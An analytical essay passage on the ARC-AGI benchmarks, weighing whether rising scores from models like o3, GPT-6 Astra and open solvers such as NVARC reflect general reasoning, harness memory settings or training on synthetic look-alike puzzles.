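Language models' scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private set within ARC Prize's cost limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. In a comment that Willison (2024) reposted, Chollet called the jump surprising and important, and said the GPT family had never shown such an ability to adapt to novel tasks.

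Chollet also disclosed in the announcement that OpenAI had trained this version on 75% of the public training set, or about 300 puzzles. ARC Prize permits this, but it hadn't tested a version without that training, so Chollet couldn't say how much the training had helped. Three hundred puzzles cover very little of the benchmark on their own, though a developer could generate many more from them.

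Scores on ARC-AGI-2 started near zero again. The publicly released version of o3 scored 3.0% at its medium setting, while the average person scored 60%, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. At high settings, OpenAI's models failed to respond or timed out on most tasks, so the 3% may understate what o3 could do. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 37.6% in December 2025. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 95.8% in November 2026, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

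Better software around a model can produce part of such a rise. In late 2025, ARC Prize verified a program by the company Poetiq that has Gemini 3 Pro refine its answers repeatedly. The program raised the model's score from 31% to 54% and the cost per task from $0.81 to $31. Both runs used the same model, so the 23-point gain can't come from extra training data.

### The colors in Gemini 3's reasoning

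When ARC Prize tests a language model, it sends each grid as rows of digits. Only the pictures shown to people have colors. ARC Prize's prompt mentions neither ARC-AGI nor colors, yet Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote in its reasoning on one puzzle, "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." ARC-AGI's pictures use these colors for 3 and 6. ARC Prize cites this as evidence that ARC-AGI data is well represented in the model.

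The model is unlikely to have guessed, since picking two different colors at random from a list of ten has a 1 in 90 chance of getting both right. It also didn't use the standard color codes for computer terminals, another common numbering, in which 3 is yellow and 6 is cyan. It had evidently learned ARC-AGI's convention, and it recognized the format from the digits alone.

But this does not show that Google trained the model on huge numbers of synthetic puzzles. The color mapping has been public since 2019 and appears in code for displaying or solving the puzzles. A model could learn it from an ordinary web crawl or from the public training tasks.

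Correct color names add little to the case for dense training. If a model with only ordinary exposure named the colors correctly in 60% of such transcripts, and a model trained on a million synthetic puzzles did so in 90% (both figures are invented), seeing the correct colors would multiply the odds of dense training by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. That would raise a 50% probability to 60%. The real effect could be smaller, because a model can practice on grids of digits without naming a color.

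The Foundation presents the transcript as only one piece of evidence, and Chollet and colleagues say they can't measure the effect or tell whether it was intended. *ARC-AGI-3* also treats progress on ARC-AGI-2 as confirmation that models had become good at reasoning, and connects that progress to the commercial success of coding agents. The Foundation therefore thinks coverage and reasoning both contributed, in unknown proportions.

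### Games without instructions

An ARC-AGI-3 environment is a small game on a 64-by-64 grid with 16 colors. On each turn, the player sees the grid and can press one of up to five keys, click a cell, or undo. Nothing moves until the player acts. The system prompt tells the model that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how to reply. It doesn't explain what the keys do or what counts as winning.

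In one public game, cd82, the player must discover that one key rotates a bucket and another dips it in paint, then use both to reproduce a pattern shown in the corner. Each game has several levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned with new demands. The designers avoided letters, numbers, recognizable objects and conventions such as green for "go".

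ARC-AGI-3 is harder to prepare for than ARC-AGI-2. ARC-AGI-2 came with 1,000 public training tasks, but ARC-AGI-3 has only 25 public games, along with 55 semi-private and 55 fully private ones. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the private games are harder than the public ones, use a wider range of rules, and overlap little with them. A generator that imitated the public games would therefore miss much of what the private sets contain.

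The designers also tried to make each game different from existing video games and from the other games in the benchmark. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solution programs combined.

This test catches only pairs of very similar games. If two games each need a 200-line program, the pair fails only if a program of 200 lines or fewer, half the combined length, can solve both. In that case, the second game adds nothing to the first. But if one game needs 100 lines and the other needs 300 that already include everything the first requires, the pair passes, because the 300-line program that solves both is only 25% shorter than the combined 400 lines. The test also can't compare the private games with practice games that a developer might generate later.

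### Scoring by the number of actions

A model gets more credit for a level if it uses fewer actions. The Foundation had ten members of the public try each game, and kept only games that at least two of them had completed. For each level, it took roughly the median number of actions among the people who finished it as the human baseline. The score is

```
level score = (human actions / model's actions)²
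```

with a limit on the extra credit for beating the baseline. A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level. One that needs five times as many gets 4%, and the Foundation stops the attempt at that point. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15, so a model that plays the first three at human efficiency and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%.

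The score therefore reflects how efficiently a model plays as well as whether it wins. A model that completed every level but took twice as many actions as humans would score 25%, and could reach 100% just by using fewer actions. OpenAI has estimated that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

Counting actions brings the benchmark closer to Chollet's definition of intelligence, which divides skill by the prior knowledge and experience that produced it. But the count covers only experience gained during the test. A model that had already practiced on a million similar games would lose no points for that practice, although Chollet's formula would include it. A high score therefore shows efficient learning only if the model had little relevant practice beforehand.

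### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

No leading model reached 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when the benchmark came out. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40%, although Google had announced a score of 77.1% for the same model on ARC-AGI-2 in February 2026. Much higher scores on ARC-AGI-3 followed within months.

The table gives scores under two test conditions. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes in its replies. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and summarizes long histories, using features from the model's developer. All scores are for the semi-private games. The Claude Opus 5 score comes from Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, the last three rows come from Faisal, and the rest come from ARC Prize and OpenAI.

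| Model | Date | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.20% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | About June 2026 | 1.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | Summer 2026 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 81.2% | – |
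| Gemini 4 Argon | By December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |

In November, Mowshowitz reported a slightly lower score of 79% for Claude Fable 5.2. The model famous for scoring 100% therefore does not lead on the standard harness.

The scores may have risen because the models became better at working out unfamiliar games, because their developers trained them on similar games, or because the software around the models (the harness) stopped them from forgetting what they had learned. The harness's effect is the easiest to measure, because a tester can change the harness while keeping the model the same.

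### Memory between moves

In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had beaten the video game Pokémon FireRed, scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so on each turn the model had to work out the benchmark game again from its past moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once it exceeded 175,000 characters, so the model lost its early observations.

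OpenAI reran the 25 public games with two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the private reasoning, and the other summarizes old material instead of deleting it. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

The model was the same in both conditions, so better training, whether in reasoning or on similar games, can't explain these 25 points. The experiment is limited because OpenAI tested its own product on public games that anyone could have studied in advance. Familiarity with those games might also have helped more once the model could remember its plans. But the finding is easy to believe, because a person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also play badly.

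ARC Prize replied that its official scores use a standardized approach, without provider-specific settings, to keep comparisons between companies fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. It now reports scores with and without those settings. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results at six settings for how much the model reasons before it acts.

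| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The score varied by 45 points across effort settings without the adapter, but hardly at all with it. Oddly, the model scored higher with no private reasoning than with a little, perhaps because it put more of its thinking into its visible replies, which the standard harness kept.

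TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* correctly points out that the widely shared comparison of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol mixes the two conditions, a mistake TNW says its own coverage had also made. On the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 55 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol. The adapter added another 36 points at maximum effort.

The title is overstated, though. GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same memory features and scored only 38.3% on the easier public games, while GPT-6 Astra scored at least 96.7% on the harder semi-private ones. Memory alone evidently doesn't produce a near-perfect score. The adapter also contains no advice about the games, and mainly gives the model access to its own earlier thinking. Human testers could use their earlier thinking too, so the adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people. The standard harness measures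 a narrower ability, which is how well a model plays when it has to decide what to write down.

Other harnesses supply more than memory. The Foundation released one that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, to show how little a public score can mean. Strands Agents reports 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 with its own harness, probably on the public games, the only ones outsiders can run. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports 75.56% on the 2026 contest's public leaderboard with an open-weight model that kept its conclusions about each game in files.

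An early experiment in *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that models already had some ability in March. The Foundation asked researchers to build harnesses using only three public games, then tested them on the whole public set. One harness, from Duke University, let the model run Python code to search its record of past moves. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87, but stayed at 0% on another, BP35. The Foundation concludes that specially engineered harnesses are a poor measure of progress because their results don't generalize. That seems right as a leaderboard policy, but the TR87 result also shows that a model with an official score of 0.50% could play at least one game very efficiently when it had a good way to use its past observations.

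### How the models played

ARC Prize publishes recordings of the public games, so we can also look for changes in how models play. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recordings of two models that scored 0.43% and 0.18%. Coding agents compared each model's reasoning with a correct strategy, and people checked the findings.

The most common failure was that a model identified what an action did but couldn't use this to form a plan. In the game cd82, Claude Opus 4.7 had identified by the fourth step that one key rotated the bucket, and by the sixth that another dipped it in paint, but it never combined these actions to copy the pattern.

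Models also mistook the games for ones they knew, such as Tetris, Frogger and Pong. GPT-5.5 played a game about combining keys as if it were Breakout, in which the player destroys bricks with a bouncing ball. These mistakes suggest that the models' training had covered popular video games but not games like those in ARC-AGI-3. In the coverage argument's terms, the models fell back on the nearest familiar kind of problem.

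In other cases, a model won a level without understanding why. In the game ka59, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required it to push objects and match shapes, and it never recovered from the mistake.

Anthropic's next model, Opus 4.8, improved slightly but still scored only 1.5%. According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), it interpreted the games as objects and systems, whereas its predecessor had seen them as pictures, and it did well on early levels.

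In GPT-6 Astra's recordings, by contrast, the model kept short notes in a notation it made up as it played. In a game with mechanisms that extend and retract, it recorded the length of each mechanism, the position of every control, and plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". When ARC Prize let it run code, it wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and moving patrols, plus one that checked its predictions against what happened.

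This is much closer to reasoning as Nwadike and colleagues define it, a search in which each step depends on what the earlier steps found. Repeating a stored solution doesn't require testing predictions. The notes are also specific to games whose rules the model had to discover, so simple recall is unlikely to explain them.

Still, the model could have learned this way of playing through practice. Rewarding a model for winning thousands of small games would probably teach it to try every key, record what happens and plan with exact coordinates. That would be real reasoning, but we wouldn't know how well it worked outside such games.

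Astra's efficiency has the same two possible explanations. With the adapter, at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to remain a weakness of AI even on games it could win. Astra may plan better than most people, or it may have needed to explore less because it had already learned what such games tend to contain. The human testers were seeing the games for the first time. Comparing the moves Astra used to explore with those it used to carry out a plan would help separate these explanations.

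### Training on similar games

OpenAI disclosed that it had trained the o3 preview on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, but ARC Prize doesn't mention in its analysis of GPT-6 Astra whether that model had trained on games like those in ARC-AGI-3. In the launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits "years of research and big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", which would be true whether or not the model had trained on such games.

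The Foundation runs the tests, so it can keep specially prepared harnesses off its official leaderboard. But it can't inspect a closed model's training data, so whether it can discount gains from training on look-alike games depends on what developers disclose.

Developers could have arranged such training fairly easily. Three games had been public since July 2025, and the full public set since March 2026. A coding model can write new games in the same format, and the signal each game gives when the player completes a level can serve as the reward for reinforcement learning. A developer might also have trained models on many kinds of games and software for other reasons, and raised their ARC-AGI-3 scores unintentionally.

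The timing is consistent with both synthetic-data coverage and general reasoning. Scores for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models all rose within nine months of the release, as we would expect if all three companies had begun training on grid games. But in the same months, models solved open mathematical problems and saturated the hardest tier of FrontierMath, which training on grid games can't explain.

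A near-perfect score gives more information than a middling one. If GPT-6 Astra had missed only the final level of one game, its average over 55 games would have dropped by roughly half a point. A score of 99.9% therefore means that it completed every level of every semi-private game. Suppose we treat each game as its own kind of problem and assume perfect play on all the games that training covered. In the formula from the second section, a score of 99.9% then requires

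```
(1 − c)·(1 − b) = 0.001
```

where c is coverage and b is the accuracy on uncovered games. If training covered 90% of the games, b must be 99%. For b to be as low as 50%, coverage would have to be 99.8%, which with 55 games means all of them.

Either the training data included a game closely resembling each semi-private one, or the model can work out games without having trained on similar ones. Complete coverage seems unlikely because the semi-private games differ so much from the public ones, though some of them could have leaked.

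This argument depends on how finely one divides problems into kinds. If "small grid game with hidden rules" counts as a single kind, a few thousand practice games could cover it completely. The score would then show very good reasoning within that kind but would be little evidence about anything else. ARC Prize notes that the games are deterministic, closed-ended and less complex than the real world. It calls Astra meaningful progress toward generalization but doesn't claim it is artificial general intelligence (AGI).

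Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, reached a similar view in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), written on the day of the release. He called the model impressive and felt vindicated that it built symbolic models of the games, an approach he had advocated for nearly a decade. He thought the key unknown was how robust this ability is, and suspected that the model would do best where answers can be checked and have many problems with open-ended work. When GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% in November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that users were finding faults in it, which suggests that a perfect score on these games doesn't guarantee reliable work elsewhere.

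The ARC-AGI-3 results also bear on the Foundation's charge about ARC-AGI-2. A model that can work out the rules of dozens of private games probably doesn't need a million practice puzzles to solve grid tasks, so GPT-6.2 Astra's 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 likely reflects a good deal of reasoning. That inference doesn't apply to Gemini 3 or Claude Opus 4.5, the models available when the Foundation first made the charge. Their successors scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, though in a harness that discarded most of their reasoning.

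ARC Prize could learn more by running those older models with an adapter. If they still did badly, memory would explain little of the rise. A new format would be another check if ARC Prize tested existing models on it under both conditions as soon as it was released, before developers could make similar tasks. Faisal reports that the Foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. Chollet wrote in December 2024 that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. The Foundation evidently thinks it can still create such tasks.

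## What open ARC-AGI solvers show

Anyone can retrain an open ARC-AGI solver without its synthetic puzzles and measure how far its score falls. Nobody outside OpenAI can do this kind of experiment on GPT-6.2 Astra. The yearly ARC Prize contest is a good source of open solvers because its winners publish their work.

Outsiders can repeat a team's procedure if the code is public, and they can run the trained model without paying to train it themselves if the weights are public. But they need a public training corpus to see everything the model learned from, or to retrain it with some of the data removed.

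Strong entries usually don't have a fully public training corpus. Many teams start from an open-weight language model, often one of Alibaba's Qwen models, and train it further on puzzles. They can publish every puzzle they used, but they don't know how many similar puzzles were in Qwen's pretraining data, which Alibaba doesn't release. The 2025 runner-up, the ARChitects, had the same problem with LLaDA-8B. Teams could avoid it by starting from a model with a public corpus, such as Olmo 3, or by not using a pretrained model at all, as the first three solvers in the table do.

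| Solver | Code | Weights | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | Public | None to publish, since it starts afresh on every puzzle | Fully known |
| Tiny Recursive Model | Public | Anyone can retrain it from random weights | Fully known |
| AlexNot | Public | None, since it has no neural network | None |
| NVARC | Public | Public | Puzzles known, Qwen's pretraining data closed |
| The ARChitects' 2025 solver | Public | Public base model | Pretraining data closed |

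### CompressARC learns from a single puzzle

CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, won third prize for papers in the 2025 contest. It has 76,000 parameters and is trained only on the puzzle it is solving. It is based on minimum description length, the principle that the best explanation of data is the one that lets you describe the data most briefly.

The tiny puzzle in the first section shows why this can work. Its three example outputs have 12 cells in total, each in one of ten colors. Listing the colors takes about 3.3 bits per cell, or about 40 bits altogether. The rule "spread the odd color over the grid" determines all 12 cells from the inputs, so if a solver can write that rule in fewer than 40 bits, it has a shorter description. The same rule fills the missing test output with 8s.

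CompressARC looks for short descriptions by training a network:

1. It creates a small network with random weights, which takes a block of numbers as input and draws all the grids in the puzzle, including the missing answer.
2. It adds up two costs. One is the amount of information in the block of numbers, and the other is the amount needed to correct the network's mistakes on the grids it can see.
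3. It adjusts the weights and the numbers to lower the total cost, and repeats this for about 20 minutes on one consumer graphics card.
4. It submits whatever the network has drawn in place of the missing answer.

Chollet and colleagues report that this method solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set and 4% of ARC-AGI-2. Coverage is zero here, so in the formula from the second section, the whole score is b, the accuracy on unfamiliar problems. GPT-4o, which had trained on a large part of the web, scored 5% on a different set of ARC-AGI-1 tasks.

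The result proves that a program can solve some ARC puzzles without prior training. It doesn't make CompressARC a general reasoner, because Liao and Gu built useful assumptions into the network. For instance, the network treats rotated or recolored versions of a puzzle alike from the start. Chollet's measure of intelligence counts such assumptions as priors, and they would help little with a word problem.

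### The Tiny Recursive Model and its relatives

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, won first prize for papers. It has 7 million parameters and, like CompressARC, starts from random weights, but it trains on many puzzles together. It keeps a draft of the answer and a separate block of working notes, both stored as numbers, and improves them in turn:

1. It reads the puzzle, the current draft and the notes, and updates the notes. It does this several times.
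2. It uses the notes to revise the draft.
3. It repeats both steps up to 16 times.

During training, the program compares the draft with the correct answer after each round, so the network learns to fix its earlier mistakes. This lets a small network do a long calculation by going over the same problem repeatedly. TRM reached 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

TRM simplifies the earlier Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which uses one network that updates slowly and another that updates quickly. In August 2025, ARC Prize published an analysis in which it removed or replaced parts of the earlier model. The two-speed design gave little advantage over an ordinary transformer of the same size. Repeatedly refining the answer and training on altered copies of each puzzle mattered much more. Most of the score came from training on the example pairs of the evaluation puzzles, and training on other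 puzzles added comparatively little.

Training on a puzzle's example pairs is fair, because every solver is allowed to see them and the model never trains on the hidden answers. The model has to learn each rule from a handful of examples, which is close to what Chollet wanted to measure. The drawback is that it needs more training before it can attempt a new puzzle.

*44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes how cheap this kind of training has become. Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch for an hour and a half on one graphics card, using the public training puzzles and the evaluation puzzles without their answers. The model matched TRM on ARC-AGI-1 for about a sixth of a cent per puzzle and solved 7% of ARC-AGI-2.

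Vakde notes that the training puzzles contain every concept the evaluation puzzles need, which is how Chollet and colleagues designed them. So if we count each broad concept as one kind of problem, about a thousand puzzles cover every kind. Yet Vakde's model and TRM both fail more than 90% of ARC-AGI-2, whose designers made puzzles that combine several interacting rules. Covering the individual concepts is evidently not enough, so coverage could explain high scores on ARC-AGI-2 only if the training data also included many of the combinations.

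AlexNot goes further and uses no neural network. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes it as an evolutionary search for the program that best compresses a puzzle, guided by hand-written pattern detectors. It solved 16 of the 120 puzzles (13.33%) in the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation set, using about 30 seconds of CPU time per puzzle. The third-placed team in 2025 had a similar score, but on the private set. Synthetic data can't account for any of AlexNot's score, but some of the credit belongs to the programmers, who chose the detectors with grid puzzles in mind.

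Case and Danger also combined AlexNot with NVARC and scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, which they take as evidence that symbolic and neural methods work better together. They may be right, but the gain is small enough that it could be luck. In *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, Nguyen and Trinh (2026) ran the released NVARC model four times on hidden puzzles and got an average score of 28.96%, about 2.6 points below the combined system's single run. They also found that repeated runs of identical systems vary with a standard deviation of about 2 points.

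The 2026 contest produced a stronger result for small models. Faisal reports that a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, that leaderboard ranks entries by their semi-private scores. The released NVARC model scored well below that, although it has about 50 times as many parameters and was pretrained as a language model. Training from scratch rules out earlier exposure to similar puzzles in a web corpus, but it doesn't rule out training on synthetic puzzles, and Faisal doesn't describe the training data.

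### Puzzle generators from re-arc to NVARC

The re-arc project supplied a hand-written generator for each of the 400 ARC-AGI-1 training tasks. Each generator can produce endless new grids, but they all follow the same rule, so re-arc adds no new kinds of problem. BARC added new rules as well as new examples by having a language model write new generators, using existing ones as seeds. The project trained one model to write a program for each puzzle and another to produce the answer grid directly.

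Later teams worked on a larger scale. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that generated more than 2.3 million ARC-like tasks from symmetries, paths across the grid and cellular automata (grids in which each cell changes according to its neighbors). The team used these tasks to train a model with only about 200 million parameters. Even an outside team with limited means can therefore generate the "millions" of puzzles that *ARC-AGI-3* describes.

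The number of training samples overstates their variety. NVARC, the winner of the 2025 contest, trained on 3.26 million samples, but these were versions of 104,539 puzzles, about 31 of each. Rotating a puzzle or swapping its colors teaches a model that orientation and color don't matter, but it doesn't add a new rule.

Nguyen and Trinh's work also shows how often differently written rules do the same thing. They wrote a small programming language for grid rules, drew 89,600 programs with distinct code from it and ran them on test grids. About 39% behaved like another program, in some cases after a rotation or reflection. The third section's assumption that half of all generated problems are repeats therefore looks reasonable. In one of their earlier generators, simple tricks such as cropping the grid or swapping one color solved 15.7% of the tasks, so a model could have answered those without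 learning the intended rule.

### How NVARC solves a puzzle

Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget of NVIDIA built NVARC on Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters. A language model wrote about 90% of NVARC's training puzzles, along with the code to produce their grids. The rest came from existing collections, including re-arc. The team cut the model's vocabulary to 16 tokens, mainly the ten colors and a few markers, so it can't write out any reasoning. It outputs the answer grid cell by cell.

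The released version then handles each hidden puzzle as follows:

1. It makes 128 altered copies of the puzzle's examples by rotating, reflecting and recoloring them, and trains a small set of added weights on them. This is test-time training.
2. It looks at the test input in 16 altered versions.
3. For each version, it builds answer grids one cell at a time and keeps every partial grid to which the model gives a probability of at least 20%.
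4. It turns each finished grid back to the original orientation and colors, then checks how probable the model finds it in eight further versions.
5. It submits the two grids that came up most often and seemed most probable.

The fourth step removes answers that look right from only one angle. The whole procedure takes 9 to 23 minutes per puzzle on one graphics processor (GPU).

Most of NVARC's score depends on test-time training and search. When Nguyen and Trinh left both out and had a larger model choose between the answers, the score fell from about 29% to 10.42%. Even after millions of practice samples, the model therefore still had to learn from the examples given at test time to solve most of the puzzles it could solve.

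The synthetic puzzles may still be what lets the model learn so quickly from a few examples, so synthetic-data coverage and general reasoning are hard to separate here. In Chollet's terms, test-time training is real skill acquisition, but the earlier practice counts as experience and lowers the measured intelligence. To find out how much the practice contributed, someone would have to train Qwen3-4B on the real puzzles alone and run the same five steps.

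### 95,993 more puzzles and no gain

*Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* contains the most extensive public test of whether more synthetic puzzles help. Nguyen and Trinh made 189 runs on the 120 semi-private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, many of which were runs to compare versions of NVARC trained on different data.

They took more care over their puzzles than earlier projects had. Their corpus has 12,000 rules, such as "take the three topmost objects, line up their upper-right corners, and keep the cells that all three cover". A program accepted a rule only if the rule behaved differently from every other rule on a fixed set of grids. The program then accepted a puzzle only if its grids ruled out up to eight similar rules and a dozen shortcut methods failed to solve it. Most rules have several puzzles, and the corpus contains 95,993 puzzles in total.

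For comparison, NVARC was also trained further on 1,920 records of real tasks from the two ARC-AGI benchmarks. Many ARC-AGI-1 tasks reappear in ARC-AGI-2, so the records cover only 1,147 different tasks.

| Further training of NVARC | Runs | Average semi-private score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 28.96% |
| 1,920 real records | 22 | 31.72% |
| Real records, then a mix with 25% synthetic puzzles | 1 | 29.31% |
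| Real records and 95,993 synthetic puzzles | 1 | 28.61% |
| Mix with 86% synthetic puzzles | 1 | 28.47% |
| Real records and 5,580 synthetic puzzles | 1 | 28.06% |
| 36,000 synthetic puzzles and 1,090 real ones | 2 | 26.88% |

The real tasks added almost 3 points, and better use of the four GPUs raised the average to 33.06%. Any single run with synthetic puzzles could have been unlucky, but all six scored below the 31.72% average for the real tasks alone, by an average of 3.7 points. The synthetic puzzles didn't help and may have done some harm.

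One alternative explanation is that adding synthetic puzzles reduced training on the real ones. In the run with all 95,993 synthetic puzzles, the model apparently trained on only two altered versions of each real record, versus 16 when trained on real records alone. But that can't explain the result of the run with 5,580 synthetic puzzles, which used 16 versions of every record and still scored only 28.06%.

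After training on the 36,000 puzzles, which came from just 72 programs, the model solved 148 of 240 new puzzles from those programs, up from 14. On real evaluation tasks, it solved 8 of 47, down from 9. This is an extreme case of shallow generalization, since the skill didn't carry over even to other grid puzzles with the same format and ten colors.

It also counts against a loose version of premise 2. Practice raises scores on unseen test items only if it resembles them in the right ways, not just in format. In the rule corpus, outputs had the same shape as their inputs in 10% of pairs, compared with 70% in the ARC-AGI-2 public evaluation set. Its inputs were about twice as large and always had six colors, and its outputs were never larger than the inputs. Each input also had a color key along its border, always in the same form. A language model that imitates real ARC puzzles would probably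 avoid most of these differences, so the study is weaker evidence about the generators a frontier company would use.

Another limitation is that the starting model, NVARC, had already trained on roughly 94,000 synthetic puzzles, so the study measured only the benefit of adding more. If NVARC's coverage was already nearly complete, more puzzles could add little, but then the model was still failing about 70% of puzzles that its training had prepared it for. If its coverage was low, the new puzzles must have been the wrong kinds. In either case, NVARC was not limited simply by the number of puzzles.

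Nguyen and Trinh also tested their models on 30 synthetic puzzles whose rules they had held back. The released NVARC solved 2, or 6 with test-time training. Versions of a stronger model, Qwen3.8-27B, solved 3 to 5 when allowed to reason at length, although single attempts by the same models solved 30% to 33% of the test inputs in the public evaluation set. We would expect this pattern if the models depended on practice with ARC's own style of puzzle. But nobody checked whether people can solve the new puzzles, which are larger and may simply be harder.

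### A 17-point gain mostly without new training

Unlike NVARC, Qwen3.8-27B can write out its reasoning, often for tens of thousands of tokens. Nguyen and Trinh raised its score on the semi-private set from 26.81% to 44.03%. They fine-tuned it on 1,036 of its own successful attempts at public puzzles, but most of the gain came from how they ran it.

The first run after fine-tuning scored 28.19%, barely higher than before. Offline, with the same limit on reasoning, the fine-tuned model solved 63 of 172 test inputs and the original solved 57, a difference that chance could easily explain. Most of the other 16 points came from changes to the inference procedure, meaning the software and schedule used to generate answers from the model.

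The contest allows 12 hours on four modest GPUs for 240 tasks, or about 62,000 tokens per test input. Qwen3.8-27B often needs more. When the software cut off the model's reasoning at 64,000 tokens, only 8% of its answers were right, compared with 42% to 86% when the model finished on its own. Allowing much longer attempts lowered the score because many puzzles then got no answer. Nguyen and Trinh therefore gave every input one long attempt before starting second attempts, and stopped the software from rereading the whole text before each answer.

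They also had the model write its rule as a Python program after drawing the grid, then ran the program on the puzzle's examples. In an offline test, 98 of 344 programs reproduced every example, and 76 of those gave the right answer on the test input. The output of a program that passes this check is much more trustworthy than a grid alone, so it is a good choice for one of the two permitted answers.

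ARC Prize had measured the original model at 42.4% with no time limit. The inference procedure thus recovered performance the model was already capable of without the contest's time limit. Someone who saw only the two scores might have wrongly credited the rise to better reasoning or more synthetic data.

The same model scores 1.5% when it has to answer without written reasoning. Nguyen and Trinh trained it to give answers directly, using 37,201 examples, over 90% of them synthetic, but this raised its score only to 2.08%. Letting the model reason at length raised its score about 28-fold. Its success on ARC-AGI-2 therefore depends on steps it works out during the test, which fits the definition of reasoning by Nwadike and colleagues. But it may have learned those steps from very similar puzzles. With two attempts at each input, the base model solved 89% of those in the public training set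 but only 49% of those in the public evaluation set. The training tasks are easier, but they have also been public for longer, and only Alibaba can say how many of them were in Qwen's training data.

Adding solutions from other models didn't help either. Training on a later set, about a quarter of which came from other models, lowered the score to 29.03% with the same inference procedure. Nguyen and Trinh suspect that the unfamiliar reasoning style or the tendency to finish later caused the drop, but they didn't test this.

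They got their best result, 56.67%, with a newer model from the same family, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, without fine-tuning it. The main difficulty was fitting the model into the memory of four GPUs, so they removed over 40% of its experts, the specialized parts that each do some of the model's work. They also let it check its programs with a tool.

### The 2026 contest

ARC Prize released the results of its 2026 contest on December 4. Four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 set, according to Faisal. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed under the name Fields Model, came first with 91.25%, which EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) also reports. Tufa Labs came second and won the separate ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. The solvers ran offline, so none could use a closed model during the test.

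The winning scores are strong evidence that the solvers can handle puzzles they haven't seen, because no company receives the private set. The scores don't show how many similar puzzles the solvers were trained on, and Faisal doesn't name the winners' base models or synthetic data. The solutions are open source, so others can now look up these details and run the removal experiment that nobody can run on a closed model.

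Frieder describes a highly ranked entry built on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the model Nguyen and Trinh used to score 56.67%. It scored 87.22% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard with the same kind of hardware and the same 12 hours. Several agents work on each puzzle separately, writing programs and testing them on the examples, and another agent inspects and revises their answers. The team compressed the model to fit the hardware, trained it to make up for the damage, and sped up the software so that more agents could run at once. It also submitted one version with extra reinforcement learning on recorded runs. Frieder concludes that no single component explains the result.

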